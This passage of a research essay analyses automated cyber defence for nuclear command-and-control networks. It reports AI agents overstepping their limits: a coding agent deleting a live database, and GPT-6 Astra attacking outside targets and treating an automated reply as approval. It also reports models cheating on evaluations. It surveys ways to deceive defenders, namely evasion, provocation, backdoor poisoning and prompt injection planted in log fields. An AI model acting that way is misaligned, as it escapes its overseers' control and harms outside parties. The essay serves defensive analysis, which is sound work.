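Much of this argument also applies to people. The night operator reads the same logs as the software, follows procedures that an adversary could learn, and has never worked through a nuclear attack either. Avin and Amadae count military staff, contractors and officials as part of the attack surface, and Boulanin suggests that a convincing fake order could stop operators from responding to an attack. People also make serious mistakes without an adversary's help. In the interview where he described MonsterMind, Snowden said NSA hackers had accidentally disabled a major router in Syria in 2012 and cut off internet access there.

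Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, accepts that AI might avoid some human failings in wartime, such as groupthink and a reluctance to abandon a failing course. But he reports that a human in the loop does not appear to correct automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may even make less effort when they share a task with a machine. Adding an operator therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will check the machine's output properly.

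The fair question, then, is whether software does worse than the people who would otherwise decide. Let q be the share of faked attacks that lead to a wrong isolation and l the share of real attacks that get through, with subscripts m for the machine and h for the human. Let f and r be the numbers of faked and real attacks, C the cost of a wrong isolation and D the cost of a successful intrusion. The software is the better choice if

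$$f\,C\,(q_m - q_h) < r\,D\,(l_h - l_m)$$

Suppose that faked and real attacks are equally common. Faked attacks trick the software into a wrong isolation 30 percent of the time and the operator 10 percent, while real attacks get past the software 20 percent of the time and past the slower operator 60 percent. The software is then better as long as a wrong isolation does less than twice as much harm as an intrusion. That might hold on an ordinary night but not during a missile alert. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no public ones for any NC3 network. The share of attacks that are faked can also change, because adversaries will fake them more often if it works.

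The objection is right that people also make mistakes, but an operator can use evidence from outside the network. Tamburrini recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile warning to be false, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. That knowledge was not in the sensor data. Petrov's judgement is only one success, though, and not every operator has the same freedom. Borrie cites Bruce Blair's argument that American missile crews who launch on preset instructions are part of an automated system, and the same would be true of a network operator who approves every isolation on a checklist.

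The other difference is that an adversary can rehearse attacks on software more thoroughly than attacks on people. With a copy of the software, an adversary can test thousands of tricks in private and then use the best one against every site that runs it. They can also study operators and their procedures, but they can't repeat the same scenario on a particular operator thousands of times.

### Which responses the argument rules out

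A more damaging objection is that "the response" covers actions with very different consequences. An attacker gains much more by triggering some of them than others:

| Response | What an attacker gains by triggering it | Must the defender know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | A distracted operator | No |
| Block one outside address | The loss of one connection, which matters if the site needs it | No |
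| Revoke an account | A locked-out user, who might be a commander | No |
| Isolate the gateway | No radar reports until the backup is running | No |
| Hack back | Damage to a third party, for which that party blames the defender | Yes |

Even the sceptics in the SIPRI volume make distinctions of this kind. Avin and Amadae advise against any autonomy or machine learning in NC3. They would allow machine learning to monitor conventional intelligence and surveillance systems, but would treat any that also serve nuclear forces as nuclear. They still advise quarantining an NC3 system under attack and switching to a backup, so they object to letting software make that decision, not to isolation itself. Boulanin thinks machine learning could help protect nuclear command and control against cyberattacks, and notes that ordinary anti-malware programs already neutralise known threats automatically.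 A ban on every automatic response would rule out those programs too.

The argument against automating the response succeeds against hack-back, in which the defender's system attacks the suspected source. An attacker can choose what triggers the counterattack and whom it hits, the damage falls outside the defender's control, and acting faster leaves less time to find out who was responsible. The argument is weak against automatically blocking a single network address, unless that address carries vital traffic.

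Isolating the gateway is the hard case. The argument is a good reason not to automate that decision while the backup line is slow and manual, although it does not prove that an operator would do better. Anyone who wants to automate it should have to show that the software is harder to trick than the operator when an adversary chooses the moment, which a good average score against ordinary intrusions would not show.

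## The case for automation confined to limited, reversible actions

The third position is to trust particular actions rather than the defending system as a whole. An organisation might let a program block one address for ten minutes but not let it isolate the gateway.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument, though it concerns software security in general and no one has tested its approach on a nuclear network. Before an attack, an accountable person decides what the software may do at machine speed and within what bounds, and sets this out in an "action envelope". The software may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

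Official advice on AI agents is similar. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes its main instruction, which is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Many developers already work this way. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 85.7 percent of the defensive systems it reviewed could take some actions themselves, but these were generally low-risk tasks such as handling alerts or running predefined repairs.

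Nuclear policy is not yet this detailed. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement among states on human control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions must stay under human oversight. A US policy statement, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, requires "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Isolating a gateway is not such a decision, so the statement does not settle whether it may be automated.

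### Four tests for an action

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because a mistaken action does less harm if it can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an AI agent that works alongside security analysts, lets the agent take only reversible steps on its own, such as ending a live session. The agent needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential, and it must write an undo script for every action it proposes.

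The undo has to be quick as well as possible. If L is the longest interruption a function can tolerate, the action passes when

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{undo}} < L$$

Suppose the gateway can do without a particular connection for one minute, and an automated system blocks that connection by mistake. Restoring it takes ten seconds, but the operator needs five minutes to notice the mistake, so the block lasts too long. A block that expires after 45 seconds stays within the limit, whatever the operator does. But its expiry also lets a real intruder back in, so a short block only gives someone time to look.

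The next test is whether the action stays inside the defender's own network, where the defender can usually see what it has done and reverse it. Nobody can write a script that reliably reverses an action on an outside computer, such as one in a foreign hospital.

A third test is whether a vital nuclear function, such as carrying warnings or orders, depends on the machine or link. This is probably the hardest test to apply, because it needs an accurate map of what depends on what. SENTINEL-RL tries each containment measure on a simulated copy of the current network, to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only working server that translates names into addresses. At the radar site, an accurate copy would show the reports stopping, but if the engineers had left the radar off the map, the copy would show no problem.

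The final consideration is whether an outsider could mistake the action for an attack. The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that current rules lack guardrails for autonomous defence with consequences across borders. Outsiders cannot see a system recording traffic, but they can see it probing a foreign server to find out who controls it. Suddenly cutting a shared satellite link could look like jamming to the other states that use it.

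An action has to pass all four tests to run without approval, so one that reaches into another country needs approval even if it is easy to undo. *SecODD* (2026) adds a condition, borrowed from self-driving cars, on where and when a system may act. Regulators may authorise a car to drive itself only on certain roads and in certain weather, and an organisation could likewise authorise an autonomous network defender only for certain machines and conditions. The framework also requires that people can interrupt each action and reconstruct it afterwards from the evidence.

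### The tests at the gateway

The table applies these tests to the fictional radar site, using the four levels of delegation described earlier. The example is illustrative because no nuclear-armed state appears to have published such a list.

| Action | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record a copy of the traffic | Full autonomy | It changes nothing on the network |
| Rank alarms and alert the operator | Full autonomy | The operator can ignore a wrong alarm |
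| Block one unfamiliar outside address for ten minutes | Veto | It ends by itself, and a fixed list protects addresses the site needs |
| Suspend a maintenance account for ten minutes | Veto | It ends by itself, and the rule excludes commanders' accounts |
| Isolate the gateway while the backup line carries the radar reports | Veto | The reports keep arriving, and staff can reconnect the gateway in seconds |
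| Isolate the gateway while the backup line is off | Approval | It cuts off warning data |
| Wipe and rebuild the gateway | Approval | It takes the gateway out of service and may destroy evidence |
| Hack back | Never | It leaves the network, nobody can reliably undo it, and it looks like an attack because it is one |

Ghanem's assignments for ordinary networks are close to these. Software may rank alerts with full autonomy and impose blocks that expire. It may isolate a working machine without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Ghanem also permanently reserves some decisions for people, including retraining the detector and changing the envelope, since software that could widen its own envelope would have no real limit.

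Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. A ten-minute block that the software renews six times an hour is in effect permanent, so the permission needs to limit total blocking time as well as the length of each block. Similarly, if twelve radar sites may each isolate a gateway for one minute, all twelve could do so in the same minute without any site breaking its rules. Preventing that requires a shared count of isolated gateways, and the system that keeps the count must also be defended.

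### The lost minute

Isolating the gateway is only partly reversible. Staff can restore the connections in ten seconds, and if the radar has stored its reports, the command centre can still receive all of them, but it can't recover the lost time. If a submarine-launched missile leaves six minutes to react, a one-minute gap uses up a sixth of that, while officers trying to work out whether an attack has begun see nothing from the radar. On a quiet night, the same gap would probably do no harm.

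A rule that lets the software isolate the gateway by itself except during a missile alert could fail at the start of an attack, because this radar might be the first sensor to detect the launch. No alert would be in force yet, so the software could still isolate the gateway and delay the reports that start the alert. Warning satellites might raise the alarm anyway, but the rule would not have protected the radar's reports during a launch, which is its purpose.

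A better rule would let the software isolate the gateway only if the backup line is already carrying the reports. Staff at this site would therefore have to switch that line on first, and an automatic backup might improve safety more than a better detector.

Confining automation to limited, reversible actions leaves the rest to a human operator, who is too slow to stop an intruder who reaches the command centre in three minutes. Until the operator acts, the software can only try to slow the intruder by blocking addresses and suspending accounts. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would be enough. The simulator results for TERLA don't show this, because that agent relied mostly on restoring machines, which this scheme leaves to people.

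### When an agent exceeds its authority

The main objection is that the software may not keep to its list of permitted actions. This matters less for a fixed rule, or for a reinforcement-learning agent that can only pick from five actions. An agent built on a language model often has general tools, such as a command line, and can attempt actions outside the list. In a 2025 case that Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes.

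Britain's AISI tested this kind of overreach in September 2026. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack. The internet was not on the list, but it appeared to be accessible by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers also switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity.

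In 29 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised targets and reached the most serious stage, trying to put malicious code into an outside software project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs stopped at the test's length limit, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside targets but did not eliminate them. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to overstep in early testing, it attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8 percent).

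GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting that a person probably hadn't written it. An approval step is therefore a weak limit if the agent decides for itself whether it has approval.

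These rates don't predict how a network defender would behave. The models were assigned to attack, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its actions by reasoning that the targets were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to the behaviour, but they still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real. A defender may end up in much the same situation as these models if it has repeatedly failed to get an intruder out of the gateway and finds an unauthorised route open.

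OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more favourable, reporting that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true, since AISI looked for one kind of misbehaviour and OpenAI used a wider set of tests. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

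The problem extends across companies and beyond simulations. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, July 2026) reported that every model AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its exercises had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The exercise covered seven models and 122 runs, and most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the programmer Simon Willison. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped containment. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use that access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

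### Limits outside the model

Supporters of limited automation reply that instructions to the model were never the right way to set the limit. In AISI's July exercise, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack, but the internet connection let them reach systems outside those networks. There is some evidence that practical barriers work. In simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up, models gave such barriers, as well as the rules, among their reasons for not completing an attack. Models' stated reasons are only indicative, but in these cases the models did not complete the attack.

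Permissions are the most familiar such obstacle. The operating system checks every command against the rights of the account that issued it, so an account with only the right to block addresses can't wipe the gateway, whatever the agent decides. Permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing a right it has. They also fail if the agent finds a flaw in the system that enforces them or gets hold of a more powerful account. Help Net Security reports that in the Zero Energy test, the attacking models started with no login credentials for the target systems and still gained administrative control. A defending agent with the same skills might be able to do the same. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI cautions that sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running software, may become less reliable as models get better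 at escaping them.

Enforcing the limit on separate hardware makes it harder for the agent to bypass. The agent runs on one computer, the switch that connects or isolates the gateway runs on another, and the link between them carries only a few commands. Taking full control of the first computer would give the agent no new powers over the second unless it found a flaw in the link or the switch. The switch can also have its own timer, which reconnects the gateway after a set period even if the agent has crashed. Separation can't stop a harmful command that is on the permitted list or protect against a switch that a supplier has tampered with.

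A one-way link goes further by removing the return path. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so data physically cannot travel back. If the gateway sends copies of its logs to the agent over such a link, the agent can study them but can't use that link to affect the gateway. This suits the first two rows of the table. It doesn't work for blocking or isolating, which need a command to travel back, and it doesn't stop false data from reaching the agent or bad advice from reaching the operator. It also could not replace the gateway's main connection, because the site has to receive queries and software updates.

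For actions that do need a return path, engineers can put a small checking program between the agent and the controls. At the gateway it might work as follows:

1. The agent sends a request in a fixed format, such as "isolate the gateway for ten minutes".
2. The checker rejects any request that has the wrong format or asks for an action not on the list.
3. The checker reads the state of the backup line from a sensor that the agent can't alter.
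4. If the backup is off, the checker refuses the request and alerts the operator. If the backup is carrying the reports, the checker passes the command to the switch.

*PocketAgents* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which language-model agents have no direct authority over the network and must submit requests to a checker. In 18 trials, the checker passed 13 requests, which led to blocks, and rejected four that did not fit the required format. In the remaining trial, the agent validly decided to take no action. The test was small, and a request in the right format may still be unwise.

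Because the checker is small, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its code follows its written rules. Ghanem cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, but notes that the proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and that it relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. If the engineers forgot to write a rule protecting the command centre's address, a verified checker would still let the agent block it.

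A second AI model could judge a wider range of requests than fixed rules can, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{escape}}}{P_{\text{error}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

For the gateway, P_error is how often the agent makes a harmful request, P_miss is how often the checker overlooks harmful requests from other sources, and P_escape is how often the agent makes a harmful request that gets through. Suppose the agent makes a harmful request 1 percent of the time and the checker overlooks 10 percent of harmful requests from other sources. If their mistakes were independent, 0.1 percent of the agent's requests would be harmful and get through. If the two models learned from similar data and the checker overlooked 60 percent of this agent's harmful requests, the figure would be 0.6 percent and ρ would be 6. For the same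 reason, Ghanem wants a person or a simple independent watchdog outside the model to have the power to halt the software, since an attacker who has corrupted a model has also corrupted every check that runs on it.

These limits restrict what the software can do but don't show whether there is an intruder, so an adversary who fakes an attack can still trigger any permitted response.

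## Whether an attacker can deceive the defending system

Software that stays within its permissions can still pick the wrong permitted action if an attacker controls what it sees. An attacker could try to deceive the software at the gateway in four ways:

- Hiding makes hostile activity look harmless, so that the software leaves an intruder alone.
- Provocation makes harmless activity look hostile, so that the software disrupts its own network.
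- Poisoning corrupts the data that the software learns from.
- Prompt injection plants text that a language model reads as an instruction.

Researchers have made each of these work, though in simulators and test systems, not on nuclear networks. Success rates run from zero to nearly 100 percent, depending largely on what the researchers let the attacker know and control. (Disguising who is behind an attack is a separate problem, which matters mainly for hack-back.)

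### The smallest change that works

Hiding and provocation are the same mathematical problem with different goals. *NetDiffuser* (2026), a study of attacks on network detectors, gives the usual version, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a model give the label the attacker wants. For a defender that acts, an action takes the place of the label:

$$\min_{\delta \in C(x)} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(x+\delta) = a^{*}$$

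Here x is the list of numbers that describes the traffic, δ is the change to x, and C(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make in practice. The defender's policy is π, and a* is the action the attacker wants the defender to take. If the attacker is hiding an attack, x describes that attack and a* is "do nothing". If the attacker is trying to provoke a response, x describes ordinary traffic and a* is "isolate the gateway".

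Suppose the detector at the gateway adds 0.02 to its score for each megabyte sent per minute and 0.5 if the destination is unfamiliar, and a score above 0.9 triggers isolation. An intruder who copies 570 megabytes to an unfamiliar destination at 30 megabytes a minute scores 1.1 and loses the connection. At 19 megabytes a minute the score is 0.88, so the theft succeeds, but it takes 30 minutes instead of 19.

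Suppose a technician's new maintenance server, also unfamiliar, receives 10 megabytes a minute and scores 0.7. If an adversary makes the gateway send that server another 11 megabytes a minute, the score rises to 0.92 and the software cuts off the radar.

Much of the early research on such tricks used images. Tamburrini cites a vision model that mistook renderings of turtles for rifles. An attacker can change any pixel in a digital image by any amount, but can change network traffic in far fewer ways. Some of the numbers that describe traffic depend on each other. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that the number of packets limits the possible ratio of bytes to packets, so a change that ignores this limit describes traffic that can't exist. Other numbers have fixed meanings in the rules that computers use to communicate, and altering them at random may break the connection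 or attract attention, according to *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025).

The attacker also controls only one side of the network traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets the attacker change 42 features, such as the size and timing of the attacker's packets, but not the server's replies. The attacks it treats as realistic could at most roughly double the value of a typical feature.

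Many experiments skip these limits and edit the numbers directly. In real traffic, a change meant to shift one number usually shifts others too. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates from edited numbers systematically overestimate what an attacker could achieve. Even saving altered traffic to a file and reading it back weakened one attack in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026).

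These limits probably constrain attackers less when they fake an attack than when they hide a real one, because a fake attack only has to set off the alarm and doesn't have to work.

### Hiding an attack

In a recent retraining experiment, Potteiger and colleagues measured how much worse a learning defender performs when attackers can hide. Each attacker started on one user's machine and saw only the parts of the network it had discovered. But it could practise against an unchanging defender for 12,500 rounds of 100 steps each, far more practice than a real intruder could expect.

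An attacker with a stealthier way to break in disrupted the critical server in 71 percent of steps against KEEP, the stronger of the two defenders. KEEP's average score fell from −14.9 against a scripted attacker to −757.5 against this one. Another attacker, which had no stealth but could flood machines with traffic to distract the defender, disrupted the server in 43 percent of steps.

The researchers assumed a 10 percent chance of detecting the stealthy break-in, so the experiment shows how much damage hiding can do but doesn't test how hard it is to hide.

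The usual defence against an attacker that hides is adversarial training, in which engineers train the defender on attacks designed to beat it. KEEP's retraining against the stealthy attacker, for example, brought the score back to −55.2. But according to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), training against known adversaries stops known attacks, while new or more general adversaries still succeed.

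Engineers can also add a detector for unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports strong results for two such detectors, but only against one family of attacks, which alters just the time between packets. An attacker who kept the timing normal and changed something else might get past them. The researchers left tests against adaptive attackers for future work.

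Research on defences often leaves out attackers who adapt to them. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) had a team of language-model agents write new defences for an emulated company network. The researchers tested each defence by replaying the same scripted attack, and about 47 percent of the defences disrupted it without breaking basic connectivity. They excluded attackers who change their plans, because with a fixed attacker any difference in outcome must come from the defence. This is a sensible experimental design, but it does not test the defences against a state trying to get into a nuclear network, which would change its plans.

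### Provoking the defender

There is less evidence about provocation, partly because standard tests aren't designed to measure it. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) altered only the attacker's traffic. It included normal traffic to count false positives, but didn't test whether an attacker could cause them deliberately.

The closest measurement comes from an older experiment, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents to protect a critical server on an emulated network of 100 machines. At each step an agent could isolate a machine, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. The attacker could make up to two healthy machines look compromised and up to two compromised machines look healthy. It chose the false readings from a short list of machines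 to make the agent's best action look as bad as possible.

Without seeing the defender's model, the attacker trained a substitute on the visible part of the network, about half of the machines in the harder of two set-ups, and chose readings that fooled the substitute. With no interference, the best defence in that set-up saved the server and kept 82 machines connected, but under the strongest attack the server was lost in almost every run.

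This attacker interfered during training, so the experiment was also a case of poisoning. It combined both kinds of false reading, so it gives no separate success rate for provocation. Still, it shows how a false alarm can do harm. The agent could isolate or reconnect only one machine at a time, so isolating a healthy machine took it off the network and gave the real intruder another turn.

Attackers can also trick language-model agents into damaging the systems they manage. In an experiment described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), crafted requests planted misleading telemetry (the data machines report about their own condition) and led agents to compromise the groups of servers they ran. A filter based on the expected structure of the telemetry blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. In industrial systems, a mistake of this kind can disconnect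 a sensor or stop a controller (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026), and at the radar site it would disconnect the radar.

One possible countermeasure is to authenticate sensor data. Each sensor would sign its reports with a secret key, so the defender could detect whether a report had been altered in transit. An attacker could still send real traffic that looks like an attack, because the sensor would sign an accurate record of the staged event.

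As a partial remedy for cloud services, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the log entries that the service generates from those that contain a visitor's own words, then linking events using only the service's entries. At the gateway, the software would give more weight to the recorded time of a connection than to the name the visitor gave. The prototype follows this design principle only in part.

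Other checks look for tampering in the stream of reports. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events sent with those received, and looking for a single source that contributes a suspiciously large share. An attacker who controlled the sender and spread false reports across many sources would probably pass both checks.

Requiring independent sensors to agree is more promising, but it involves a trade-off. Suppose that the site has three sensors and that a trick, whether for hiding or provocation, fools each of them 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The rule for isolating the gateway determines how often each deception works:

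| Sensors that must report an attack before isolation | Provocation succeeds | Hiding succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A strict rule protects the radar link from false alarms but makes it easier for an intruder to hide. It may still be the better choice if losing the link would do more harm than an intrusion. The benefit also depends on the sensors being independent. If all three read the same log, a trick that works on one will work on the others, and every figure in the table becomes 10 percent. Nobody seems to have published a test of such voting on an autonomous network defender facing an attacker who knows the rule.

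### Corrupting what it learns

Poisoning can make a defender perform worse overall, or it can plant a backdoor. A defender with a backdoor behaves normally until it sees a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then does what the attacker wants.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in an agent that defended the CAGE Challenge 2 network, so that a trigger made the agent do nothing. The attacker could read and edit the records from which the agent learned, but could not change the simulator's code. When the attacker altered 1 percent of the training steps, the trigger worked 93 percent of the time on average, although results varied considerably between training runs. With 0.5 percent altered, it worked 31 percent of the time. The success rate of two older attacks never exceeded 6 percent.

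The older attacks give the agent false rewards for the wrong action, and an example in the paper shows why small ones fail. Suppose the right action leads to one point at every later step, and each step of delay reduces a point's value to the agent by 10 percent. The future points are worth 9 in total. If no reward can exceed 1, a false reward of 1 is too small to outweigh them. A large enough false reward would work, but a simple check for impossible rewards would catch it.

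The newer attack instead falsifies the agent's memory. After the agent makes a good move, the attacker edits the record to show that the trigger was present and the agent made the wrong move. The wrong move then appears to have earned the 9 points that followed plus a bribe of 1, which makes it look better than the good move. Without this edit, the attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

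Poisoning had little effect on the agents' normal performance when the trigger was absent. An agency that tested a poisoned defender against ordinary attacks would see good scores and might deploy it.

An attacker without access to the training records can still plant a backdoor later in the supply chain. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes backdoors that enter through a software component or in the packaging of a finished model. An attacker can also poison a system with genuine data. Some newer detectors use a set of labelled examples each time they classify new traffic. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, studied attackers who influence which examples go into that set, using only unaltered traffic records. Signatures on the data would not help in that case, because every record is authentic.

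Defenders have several countermeasures, but each has limitations. Han and colleagues had their agent assume that some readings were false and search for corrections that would make the best action look good again. This reduced the share of runs in which the attacker compromised the server from almost 100 percent to under 30 percent on average. It helped even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false readings, and it did little harm when there was no attack. But it slowed training considerably, and the attacker in the test did not adapt to it.

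Some defences against backdoors look for the trigger while the agent is working. Rathbun and colleagues point out that their attack works with many triggers, so the attacker can choose one that a particular defence will miss. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) instead searches for sequences of inputs that make a finished agent misbehave. It needs no access to the agent's internals or training data, which suits a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. But it needs a simulator and can only find triggers that the simulator can produce.

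### Instructions planted in the logs

Prompt injection threatens only defenders built on language models, since a fixed rule or a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't read text as instructions. When someone tries to log in with a false username, the system records that name in its logs, so an attacker can use the username field to write instructions to a model that reads them.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could deceive GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The attacker had no password or inside access and could only send traffic to a public service. The attacker knew that a language model would read the logs but did not know its instructions. The model had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an intrusion harmless, omitted it or played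 it down in a summary, or advised doing nothing.

Two of the four kinds of message mostly failed. Plainly telling the model to ignore its instructions never changed a label, and instructions disguised as encoded text never worked on any task. Messages that claimed to come from someone in authority and messages that imitated the log system's formatting succeeded much more often. The table gives their success rates, with an average for all four kinds in the last row.

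| Attack and task | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a keyword filter | Marked fields and a fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, labelling | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated formatting, labelling | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated formatting, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
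| Imitated formatting, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all attacks and tasks | 27% | 17% | 13% | 12% |

Each rate comes from 120 malicious log entries, so differences of less than about nine points may be due to chance, but the rise from 15 to 33 percent in the first row is larger. A model limited to a fixed set of answers still processes the false claim before it produces one.

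The summaries are the most worrying result for a command centre. With no defence, imitated formatting corrupted 96 percent of them. Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down, and none explicitly called it harmless, so a monitor that searched for false "harmless" labels would have missed them. An operator who relied on such a summary would have no reason to check the gateway.

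A newer model might resist these messages better. But the attacker in this test couldn't see the model's answers and try again. The model could also only give advice, and Pandey and Bhujang think agents with tools are probably more exposed. They recommend allowing a model to advise inaction only when a program can check the evidence for it.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* proposes confining the model to a closed list of actions. This would stop an injected message from making the model run an attacker's program, but the message could still make it isolate the gateway if isolation is on the list.

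### What carries over to closed networks

Attackers targeting a classified network would lack much of the data and access that the experiments give them. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises studies that assume the attacker has all the training data or can query the detector without limit. Some attacks avoid querying the target by using a substitute model, but *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that the attacker then needs training data that resembles the victim's network traffic. Few outsiders could collect a sample of the radar site's traffic. An attacker also couldn't practise on the gateway thousands of times, because a failed attempt might lead staff to investigate.

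An attacker would also find it harder to plant text in a closed gateway's logs, because the gateway has no public service to send messages to. A company that runs a shared satellite link may well have one, so being closed protects NC3 better than it protects the wider set of nuclear-relevant systems.

Han and colleagues found that false readings chosen using one type of learning agent also misled another type, and they concluded that keeping the model secret is not an effective countermeasure. Their attacks were generally weaker when the attacker could see only a third of the machines, so hiding the network's layout may help more than hiding the model.

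A closed network does less to prevent backdoors than other kinds of deception, because a backdoor can arrive inside a product that the defender buys. The supplier doesn't need to know the network in detail, but the adversary needs a way to show the backdoor's trigger to the agent later, which may be the hardest part on a closed network.

Defenders also have few attacks to use for adversarial training if few intruders have reached their network. Engineers can borrow examples from civilian networks, where the equipment and traffic are different, or invent attacks in a simulator, but simulators can be inaccurate. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple imitation of a language-model analyst from earlier published results and compared it with the real model. The imitation predicted that plain commands to ignore instructions would fool an undefended model 92 percent of the time when it labelled logs.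 The real figure was zero, so a team that relied on the prediction would have prepared for the wrong attack. Across all the labelling tests, the predictions were wrong by an average of 30 percentage points.

Traffic on a closed network is probably more regular than traffic on an office network, which should make unfamiliar inputs easier to spot. But it may not stay regular in a crisis. If the software treats everything unfamiliar as hostile, a real emergency could trigger its defences even without an adversary. Engineers could instead have the software stop acting and call the operator whenever traffic looks unfamiliar, but an adversary could then turn off the automatic defence by sending unfamiliar traffic.

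## Whether an attacker can overwhelm the defending system

An attacker who can't make false evidence convincing may still be able to flood a defender with more events, alarms or attacks than it can handle. A flood can overload the defending computers or the people who review the alarms, or it can hide one real intrusion. A state can buy more computers fairly quickly, but trained staff are harder to add. Neither helps much if nobody can tell which alarm is real.

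### Exhausting the machine

In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that could reportedly disarm intrusion detectors. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) calls Stick's method an alert flood attack. It works because a detector must try to report every alert to an operator, and each attempt uses some of the detector's resources. According to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), designers can easily overlook this because they build detectors for ordinary traffic, which rarely triggers alerts. Past a certain rate of alerts, the detector loses some of them or stops working.

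Suppose the sensor at the gateway can report 100 alerts a second and an attacker sets off 1,000 a second. The sensor drops nine out of ten. If it drops them at random, the operator has a 10 percent chance of seeing the alert from an intrusion that sets off only one, and a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one alert from an intrusion that sets off five.

Today's computers can report alerts much faster than those of 2001, so the capacity to respond may run out first. If a site can rebuild only one computer at a time and each rebuild takes 20 minutes, it can rebuild three an hour. An attacker who makes four an hour look compromised will keep it falling further behind. In simulations by Potteiger and colleagues, a flooding attacker succeeded without stealth, which is some evidence that this can work.

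### Why most alarms are false

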